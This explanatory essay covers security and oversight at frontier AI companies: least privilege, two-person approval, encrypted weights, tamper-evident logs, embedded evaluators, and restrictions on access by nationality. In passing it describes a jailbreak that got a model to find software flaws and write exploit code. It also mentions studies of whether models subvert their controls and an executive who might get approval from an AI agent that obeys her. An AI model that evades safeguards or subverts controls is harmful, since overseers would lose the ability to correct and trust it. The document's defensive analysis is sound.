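A board that isn't sure about a developer can give her access to part of the cluster for a fixed time and block her from some files. Suppose she asks for 1,000 of the 100,000 chips for 30 days to test a new training method. The company could apply several security measures to her request, each of which would stop some kinds of misuse but not others.

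Many of these measures come from advice on preventing the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights.

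### What 1% of a cluster can do

With H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed, the request comes to

$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, so she is asking for nearly 5% of that.

Modifying a model that already exists takes far less. If she retrains the company's best model, with 100 billion weights, on 100 million tokens (several hundred books' worth of text), she needs

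$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 42 hours of work for one chip, and she has requested 720,000 chip-hours. Her 1,000 chips could do the retraining in two and a half minutes, not counting the time to load the model. Copying the 200 gigabytes of weights takes almost no computation, and one of the cluster's 400-gigabit links can carry them in four seconds.

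A rule that sends every job above 10,000 chip-hours to a reviewer would therefore catch her honest request but miss the retraining and the theft. Lowering the threshold to 40 chip-hours would catch the retraining and many ordinary experiments, but still miss the theft. The reviewer also has to know which weights the job may load. If the job needs none, the main risk is that the chips will be wasted or used for something else. If it needs the company's best model, the reviewer should check it carefully even if it runs for only ten minutes.

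### Least privilege

Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The developer's account could start jobs on up to 1,000 chips, read the training data named in her request and save results in one folder. She could not open the protected weights, log in to a colleague's machine or raise her own quota.

If the intern's colleagues describe the sabotage at ByteDance accurately, keeping people off each other's machines would have prevented it. Least privilege also limits what a spy can collect by browsing. But it would have done little to stop the researcher who mined bitcoin on university supercomputers, because he could already run jobs on them. The developer could likewise run unauthorized jobs on her 1,000 chips.

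Limits are hard to set in practice because nobody knows in advance what access a task will need. If a developer's run stalls on day 12, she may need to see network data that only administrators can read. If she has to wait a day for permission each time this happens, she will probably ask for administrator access at the start of her next project, and a busy manager will probably grant it. Permissions then accumulate, because people who lack access complain about it and those with too much rarely do.

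### A second person's approval

Two-person authorisation means a second, independent person must approve a sensitive action. Here, the company might require it for loading protected weights or exceeding the quota.

The approval has to cover the program itself, because otherwise a developer could describe one job and run another. Software can compute a hash of the code the approver read, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The scheduler then runs only a program with the same fingerprint. The data and settings need fingerprints too, since the same training program can make a model safer or more dangerous depending on them.

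How the company chooses the approver also matters. Suppose one colleague in 100 would knowingly approve a harmful job. If the company picks the approver at random, she has a 1% chance of getting such a person. If she can choose from 50 colleagues and knows them all well, the chance that at least one is willing rises to

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

In practice she would have to sound people out, and any of them might report her. One of her subordinates would be a poor choice of approver because he may find it hard to refuse her.

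Review by a second person is most useful against carelessness, because a colleague can often spot an exposed password or an open network connection. It works badly when there are too many requests. If fifty developers each submit four jobs a day, reviewing all 200 for five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, or about two people's working days. Five minutes also isn't enough to find well-hidden sabotage. If only one job in 50 loads protected weights and the company reviews only those, the approver has four a day and can spend an hour or more on each.

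### Permissions that expire

Her access could end automatically after 30 days. This would limit how long a stolen password is useful. It would also close accounts that companies forget to close, a problem the inspector general found at the US National Science Foundation.

When a developer's access expires, the cutoff has to apply to her running programs as well as her logins. Otherwise, a job she starts shortly before the deadline could keep its access to the weights for weeks. Expiry doesn't affect files she has already copied.

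Deadlines are awkward for research because jobs can run late. If faulty hardware delays her run by four days, it won't be finished when her access ends on day 30. The company could renew her access automatically, but then the deadline would limit little. Holding a new review could leave 1,000 chips idle. A reasonable compromise is to let the approved job finish but stop her from starting another.

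### Separate control of weights and chips

If she does need the protected model, the company can let her use it without letting her open the file:

1. The company encrypts the stored weights, and the cluster's administrators don't have the key.
2. A separate team holds the key and keeps a list of approved programs.
3. When her job starts, a key server checks the fingerprints of her program and of the software on the machine, then sends the key directly to that machine.
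4. The machine decrypts the weights in its memory, runs the job and writes any new weights to locked storage.

The administrators can stop a developer's job but can't read the model's weights, while the team with the key to the weights has no chips to run them on. An insider on either team would therefore need help from the other to run the model. A third permission should control which model the public gets. A developer who secretly retrains the model would then have only an altered copy in locked storage until somebody with that permission agrees to release it.

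The weights are still exposed while the job is running. An administrator with full control of the machine may be able to read its memory, unless the chips encrypt it. People who can physically reach the hardware, including a cloud provider's staff, may find a way to access the weights without permission. An approved program might also hide pieces of the weights in its output.

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4. It required two people to approve access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. At 10 megabits a second, for example, 200 gigabytes would take 44 hours to copy out instead of a few seconds, which gives a monitor time to notice. But the same month Anthropic revised its safety policy so that this standard of security still had to withstand outsiders and less skilled employees, but no longer sophisticated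 insiders.

### Records the user cannot alter

Allan Scherr could reset his own usage record at MIT because the system that ran his programs also kept the accounts. A company can prevent this by sending each record immediately to a separate machine that the developer can't control.

It can also link the records so that any later change is obvious. If $r_n$ is the newest record and $H$ is the function that calculates a fingerprint, each entry gets the fingerprint

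$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

which depends on the previous entry's fingerprint as well as the new record. Someone who alters record 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. If an outsider keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint each day, even the person who runs the logging machine can't rewrite the past without the outsider's copy revealing it.

Such records would expose mining fairly easily if someone compares what ran with what the company approved. They also help to identify a saboteur, as login records did at ByteDance, but only after someone had found the altered code by chance. Records prevent misuse only if the insider expects someone to read them. They also contain only what the software could detect, so if an insider lies about why she ran a job, the log accurately describes the job but contains no evidence of her reasons.

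| Measure | Private gain | Sabotage | Espionage | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Little effect within her own quota | Keeps her out of other people's jobs | Limits what she can read | Limits the damage |
| Second approver | Stops obvious mining code | Catches visible tampering | Stops her from loading weights alone | Often catches the mistake |
| Expiring permissions | Ends it after 30 days | Ends it after 30 days | Cannot recall a copy | Closes forgotten accounts |
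| Separate control of weights and chips | No effect | Protects the released model | Makes copying the weights much harder | Prevents accidental exposure of the file |
| Protected records | Reveals it afterwards | Helps to identify the person | Shows which files she opened | Shows what went wrong |

### When a chief executive makes the request

These measures are weaker if the person requesting access can change them. A chief executive can appoint the administrators, choose her own approver or tell the security team that her project is exempt. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security that is robust against senior executives, to prevent secret loyalties and to keep people from using models without safeguards.

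A chief executive who wants the 1,000 chips and the protected weights would need approval from somebody she can't dismiss. The board might appoint that person, or another organisation might hold one of the keys. She would also need approval to change the access rules, since otherwise she might be able to replace the software that stops her from loading the weights.

Davidson and colleagues propose further safeguards that don't depend on controlling one person's account. Companies would tell others how they use their compute, and would share their models' capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group had exclusive access to them. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the training code. AI systems that do research would refuse to help anyone get around security. This last proposal matters more as agents take over from administrators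 and approvers, because an executive could otherwise get her second approval from a model that obeys her.

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that she couldn't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and people understood the reasons for them. A leader might also never consider a coup if she never had a clear opportunity. These are good reasons to put the safeguards in place early, but they don't solve the problem that a chief executive controls the security team's pay and promotions. A company by itself can probably do no more than make sure that she can't weaken a safeguard without the board finding out.

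### Evaluators inside the companies

People who don't work for the chief executive could provide a stronger check. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains why it wanted this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught it.

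An evaluator with a developer's access can also misuse it as a developer could. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. On 5 October, according to two people who knew of the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

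Some evaluators need more access than an ordinary employee has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside cyber evaluators work with reduced safeguards so that they can measure a model's abilities accurately.

Ten days after that date, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier. It has similar publication rights, and its access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

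OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed one. Under it, a team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them or on their successors. The terms differ considerably from those METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
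| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls and whether anyone could detect it |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI must approve staff in advance or be told before a substantive conversation |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that OpenAI holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
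| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it when the need is strong enough. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. At OpenAI, access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

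Apollo's team also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The team can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers will know that some evidence is missing but not what it is.

The other three agreements are narrower still. The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi calls the projects valuable but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be needed to find out whether the company applied two-person approval or quietly excused an executive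 from it.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Limited contact with employees is a serious loss because they can tell an evaluator which question she has forgotten to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, but this still isn't employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the term.

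OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC story. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is a problem for evaluators because they depend on people who are willing to.

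### Who pays the evaluators, and what they can publish

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

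On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates, and Accenture appears not to meet it. METR uses its own money and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

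Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI take part voluntarily and choose their evaluators, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may wonder whether the company will invite them back. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure in their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report.

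METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report since the promises, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives the headline finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. He also said that the study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

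McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. One remedy would be to have two evaluators with no financial ties to each other examine the same evidence, although that would give more outsiders privileged access.

### What the limits cost

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun "tenting" sensitive projects, so that only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it or see its files. The company also developed some models on computers without an internet connection and controlled entry with fingerprint scans. The restrictions frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to any particular breach and was investing heavily in security and privacy.

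This fits the wide access to shared code that employees described to Reuters, because a company can close off its most secret projects while leaving most of its code in one place. The Indian Express reports that staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and later shared it with some board members.

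In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to one person familiar with the change. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. Will DePue, who left the company in April, was more critical, saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Moving so many engineers suggests that OpenAI was by then willing to give up some speed, but also that it had a lot to fix in its security.

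Cathedral Systems, a security company, says it broke into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

Limits on access slow the daily work of honest developers. If a developer tries 20 changes to find the cause of a fault, and each needs an approval that takes four hours, she spends 80 working hours waiting, or half a working month. Her approver could instead accept a range of changes in advance, but would then examine each one less closely. Approvers also gain power over their colleagues' work, and could delay a rival's project by repeatedly asking for more information.

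Restricting access also leaves fewer people who might notice a fault. Suppose each person with full access has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault and a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the access. If people act independently and each has probability $p$ of doing something, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| People with full access | Chance that someone finds the fault | Chance that someone would misuse the access |
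|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.3% |

These rates are invented, and a company that keeps the right ten people will have a better than 40% chance of finding the fault. But with them, cutting access from 100 people to ten lowers the chance of misuse by nine percentage points and the chance of finding the fault by almost 60. Whether the company should make that cut depends on how much worse the misuse would be than the fault. It can reduce this loss by letting the other 90 people query the model, read its training records and test their ideas on a smaller model, none of which requires access to the weights.

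These rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. Suppose the company's model starts giving dangerous instructions at night, and only its creator knows how to repair it. Many organisations keep an emergency account for such cases. Such an account would give her access at once, alert several other people, record everything she does and expire after a few hours. But an ambitious creator could invent or cause an emergency to get that account.

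The company can remove much of the urgency by taking the model out of service or going back to an earlier version. Neither requires the creator or access to the inside of the model. The repair can then wait until a second person is available to approve each step. This works less well if customers can't do without the model or the earlier version has the same fault. The company may then have to give the creator access while a colleague watches.

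But a colleague who doesn't understand the repair can't judge it. The company would need to train a second person who could do the work herself, which takes months of a skilled researcher's time. She would also need the same access as the creator, so the company would have one more insider to trust.

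## Excluding people by nationality

Companies mostly base a developer's access on what their task needs, but governments have sometimes based it on citizenship. A citizenship rule is a restriction by status, which depends on who a person is, rather than by conduct, which depends on what they do, such as running an unapproved program.

A computer's owner can enforce a rule based on nationality by checking passports before anyone uses the machine. A rule about conduct takes more work, because somebody has to watch what users do and understand it. But a nationality rule also shuts out people who would never misuse the machine, and it places no limit on those with the right passport. The US government tried to restrict computing this way in 1985, and did so again in 2026 with an AI model.

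### The campus supercomputers

Early in 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities, where thousands of academic researchers would do unclassified work. The White House and several departments were already drafting a national policy on foreign users, so NSF wrote its own limit into the contracts. According to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, the clause barred citizens of China and of countries in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance.

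The universities refused to sign. NSF then offered a weaker clause requiring each centre to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. The University of California at San Diego accepted it, as did the centre near Princeton, which kept the option of withdrawing if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected even to this, and NSF dropped the clause for them. The magazine's later report, *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, says instead that every contract contained a reminder about future policy. The difference may not have mattered much, since NSF's general counsel said the foundation would have to enforce any policy the president signed.

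The case for the ban came mainly from the Defense Department. Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, reports that officials worried less that Soviet scholars would steal the technology than that they would use it to solve problems in aerodynamics, nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who argued most strongly for the ban, said it made no sense to let people use machines in America that the government wouldn't export to their countries. He also claimed that visiting scientists from the Warsaw Pact were often known or suspected intelligence agents.

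Academics replied that a Soviet scientist was unlikely to reveal a secret weapons project by running it on an American university's computer. Time on the machines was also scarce, and committees of scientists decided who got it. Universities objected most to enforcing the restrictions themselves. Stanford had already refused in 1982 to enforce State Department restrictions on Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, and cancelled his visit instead.

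On 3 November 1985 the council of the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, issued a statement against the restrictions. The council accepted that the government could classify information essential to defence, and it didn't dispute that a foreign scholar might misuse a supercomputer. But it called limits on unclassified university facilities an unprecedented intrusion into academic freedom, and said that universities must resist any government attempt to dictate who used the facilities. It also predicted that the limits would eventually threaten America's technological lead.

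### What officials privately considered

Officials wanted the ban partly to protect a secret arrangement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. The declassified papers in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) describe how both governments attached conditions to foreign sales so that citizens of communist countries could not use the exported machines. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas for this purpose. American negotiators had promised to deal with access at home, and feared that the arrangement would collapse if they didn't.

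An interagency group met on 12 August 1985 to choose a policy. For computers at universities and private companies, it had three options.

| Option | Who would enforce it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The government, through visas, with immigration officers and the FBI watching those who might try | Strongest protection, and consistent with Japan's practice | Ends harmless joint research and may provoke retaliation against American scientists |
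| No access, with exceptions | The government decides each case, and the centres carry out much of the work | Allows some exceptions that academics want | Slow, and weakens the case for strict conditions abroad |
| Monitored, "indirect" access | Managers of the computer centres, who screen each program | Basic science continues, and managers learn what the programs do | Complicated, and easier to abuse |

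The options paper made a large concession to the third option by recording apparent agreement that foreign scientists were unlikely to run military work on American machines if they believed somebody was monitoring it. The danger was unmonitored use. Scientists from the restricted countries had already had hundreds of hours on US supercomputers, which some officials thought was enough for significant military work. The paper doesn't cite a case of anyone doing such work.

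The group nevertheless chose "no access" as its opening position for talks with universities. Most agencies also wanted a strict ban on access to the government's own supercomputers. The Energy Department and the White House science office withheld support because they thought the facts behind the ban weren't well developed.

NSF then tried to show that the problem was small. John Connolly, who ran its computing office, had the names of 700 lead researchers checked against State Department records, which turned up two Czech citizens. He called this a 1% problem at most, though two in 700 is under 0.3%. But the check covered only lead researchers, and visiting scholars and students could also use the machines.

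In September NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed restricting access according to users' conduct. The centres would lock and staff their computer rooms, require passwords, record use to the millisecond and give intelligence agencies lists of users. Anyone who used more time than their research justified would attract attention. Bloch thought people who abused legitimate access were a greater danger than intruders. Nationality still mattered in his plan, because he expected "loyal American scientists" to watch Soviet-bloc colleagues more closely.

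The outcome is unclear. In February 1986 an editorial in the Los Angeles Times, *Big Brother Wins Another*, reported that the government had "apparently won" stringent restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars at the NSF's centres, by then five in number. It doesn't give the terms of any rule. It also urges the universities not to agree to the restrictions, so they may still have had a choice. The editorial is reasonable evidence that the government secured restrictions for a time, but it doesn't establish which of the three options the government adopted or when the restrictions ended.

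### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The letter, quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explicitly included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

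Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that sells a model online may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. LBC reports that Amazon's cloud service also withdrew the models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

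The Commerce Department did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests it was probably an "is informed" letter under a 2018 export control law. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often used them to stop sales of chip technology to specific Chinese buyers, but the article calls a letter covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

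The government at first gave no details of its concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic later said the concern followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

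Banning foreigners was an odd way to address a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same prompt. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left every American customer able to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests regardless of who sends them. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

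### What the accounts disagree about

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and the jailbreak minor. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. This is the company's account of their opinion, and the department has not published evidence for a more serious view of the jailbreak.

Explanations for the reversal also differ in emphasis. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the reversal to security commitments. Anthropic describes both the classifier and several promises, including earlier government access to some new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint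 research. These promises go well beyond repairing one flaw, so the order may have given the government leverage to obtain them, intentionally or not.

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but nobody can test it while the reasons for the order stay private.

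Accounts differ on whom the order covered. RUSI quotes the phrase "foreign national", while another Just Security article, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), says the licence requirement applied to "foreign persons". US export rules don't normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the wording could determine whether an engineer with permanent residence kept her access. The controls lasted 18 days, though reported lengths range from two weeks to roughly three.

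### Machine time and models

| | NSF supercomputers, 1985–86 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government restricted | Time on particular machines | Use of a model, wherever it ran |
| Whom it meant to exclude | Citizens of the Soviet bloc and some other countries | Every foreigner |
| Who had to enforce it | Universities under NSF's clause, or visa officers and the FBI under the strictest option | Anthropic |
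| Time to prepare | Months of argument | None |
| Main cost | A long dispute, and possibly some scholars' research | All customers' access for 18 days |

The universities could have enforced a ban but refused. Anthropic was willing to comply but couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so a rule aimed at foreigners in 2026 also shut out Americans. A supercomputer centre knew its users because each had applied for time, whereas an online service has a great many users it never meets.

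In both disputes, excluded users had alternatives. In 1985, officials counted 65 supercomputers in the United States outside the Defense Department. Two of these were private machines available to any paying customer, and a ban limited to campuses would not have covered them. In 2026, if Anthropic's tests were right, another company's model could have given anyone the help that the jailbreak provided.

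A restriction on machine time also becomes outdated quickly. In 1985, "supercomputer" meant a machine that performed more than 100 million operations a second. At its peak, one H100 chip can perform about ten million times as many, though on less precise numbers.

The 2026 order may have damaged trust more than it disrupted work. RUSI argues that it showed America's allies they could lose a leading model overnight, which strengthens the case for building their own or relying on Chinese models that anyone can download. Companies also learned from the order that they might need to know their users' citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider controls for this.

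A later Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, instead restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s.

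This rule still restricts access by status, but it applies to companies rather than individuals. A Chinese citizen who works for an American firm can keep access, and a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by hiring Americans. Suppliers can usually find out where a business customer has its headquarters more easily than they can find out which passport each employee holds, although owners can hide behind other companies.

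### The argument for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion are right that conduct is hard to judge, and a ban by nationality avoids having to judge it. In the 1980s Soviet scientists asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the effect of a nuclear war on the atmosphere, a question many scientists considered important. Donald Goldstein, a Pentagon official, saw an obvious overlap with calculating what a nuclear explosion would do to an American target. Somebody monitoring the machine might have understood every line of the program and still not known what its author would do with the results.

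Excluding people by nationality is also simple to administer. Bryen seriously doubted that the government could handle exceptions in any meaningful way, and every exception gives an official a chance to make a mistake. An employee's home government can also threaten his relatives or offer him a career, and his employer may never find out. A jury convicted a former Google engineer, a Chinese national, of stealing AI secrets for China.

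His case and that of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI have revived the argument. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports the concerns of Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, an American group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. She says that a foreign employee can do harm without stealing a model, because knowing what a company is working on and with whom is valuable in itself.

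### Nationality as a predictor

Suppose a fraction $f$ of a company's developers are foreign, and each is $k$ times as likely as a citizen to misuse access. Excluding all of them removes this share of the expected misuse:

$$\frac{f k}{f k + 1 - f}$$

Take 1,000 developers, 400 of them foreign, and suppose that one citizen in 1,000 would misuse access.

| How much likelier foreigners are to misuse access | Share of misuse removed | Honest people excluded |
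|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% | More than 399 of the 400 |
| 3 times | 67% | About 399 of the 400 |
| 10 times | 87% | 396 of the 400 |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real value of $k$, which probably differs between countries and between kinds of misuse. Exclusion looks better in this calculation than some critics suggest, because it would remove most of the misuse if $k$ were large enough. But even if foreigners were ten times as likely to misuse access, 99% of the people excluded would have done nothing wrong. If foreigners are no more likely to misuse access, excluding them would prevent no more misuse than dismissing 400 people at random.

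A ban would also lower $k$, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit people whom the ban didn't cover. Saudi officials had a US citizen, Ahmad Abouammo, working for them inside Twitter. Many other kinds of misuse have nothing to do with nationality. Tian Keyu, who interfered with a colleague's jobs at ByteDance, was a Chinese student at a Chinese company. A ban can also miss the foreigners it was meant for. The draft US policy of 1985 applied to "non-resident aliens", so it would not have covered the engineer charged at OpenAI, who is a permanent resident.

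### Losing the people who do the work

Sanger reported in 1985, citing several studies, that more than half of engineering doctoral students in America were foreign. AI companies now depend on foreign talent in a similar way. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. A ban based on nationality would affect a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere. The same article reports that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degrees in China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions.

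Excluded researchers can take their skills elsewhere, including to China, which is recruiting researchers. In a discussion of federal research grants, the Federation of American Scientists argues that rejecting people over their affiliations makes it more likely that a hostile state will acquire their ideas. This argument is plausible for someone with a valuable idea and few other offers, but less convincing for a developer who could join a company in London or Toronto. America would still lose that developer's work.

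Exclusion can also interfere with safety. During the June order, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the company was building and testing a better safeguard for Fable 5 to fix the flaw that worried the government. Any foreign engineer who knew the old safeguard well would have had to help without running the model.

### Vetting individuals

The main alternative is to vet each person. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, a week before the order to Anthropic. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies by 3 October. The government's help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but companies don't have to accept it and agencies don't have to include vetting. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier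 considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and dropped the idea after companies objected.

Other industries already restrict access by nationality. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country, or a "deemed export". Defence and chip companies therefore keep written plans that specify which employees may see what. Under one set of arms export rules, nationality alone does not rule out access in certain cases. The company must instead either rely on a security clearance from its host country's government or check whether the employee has "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or citizens.

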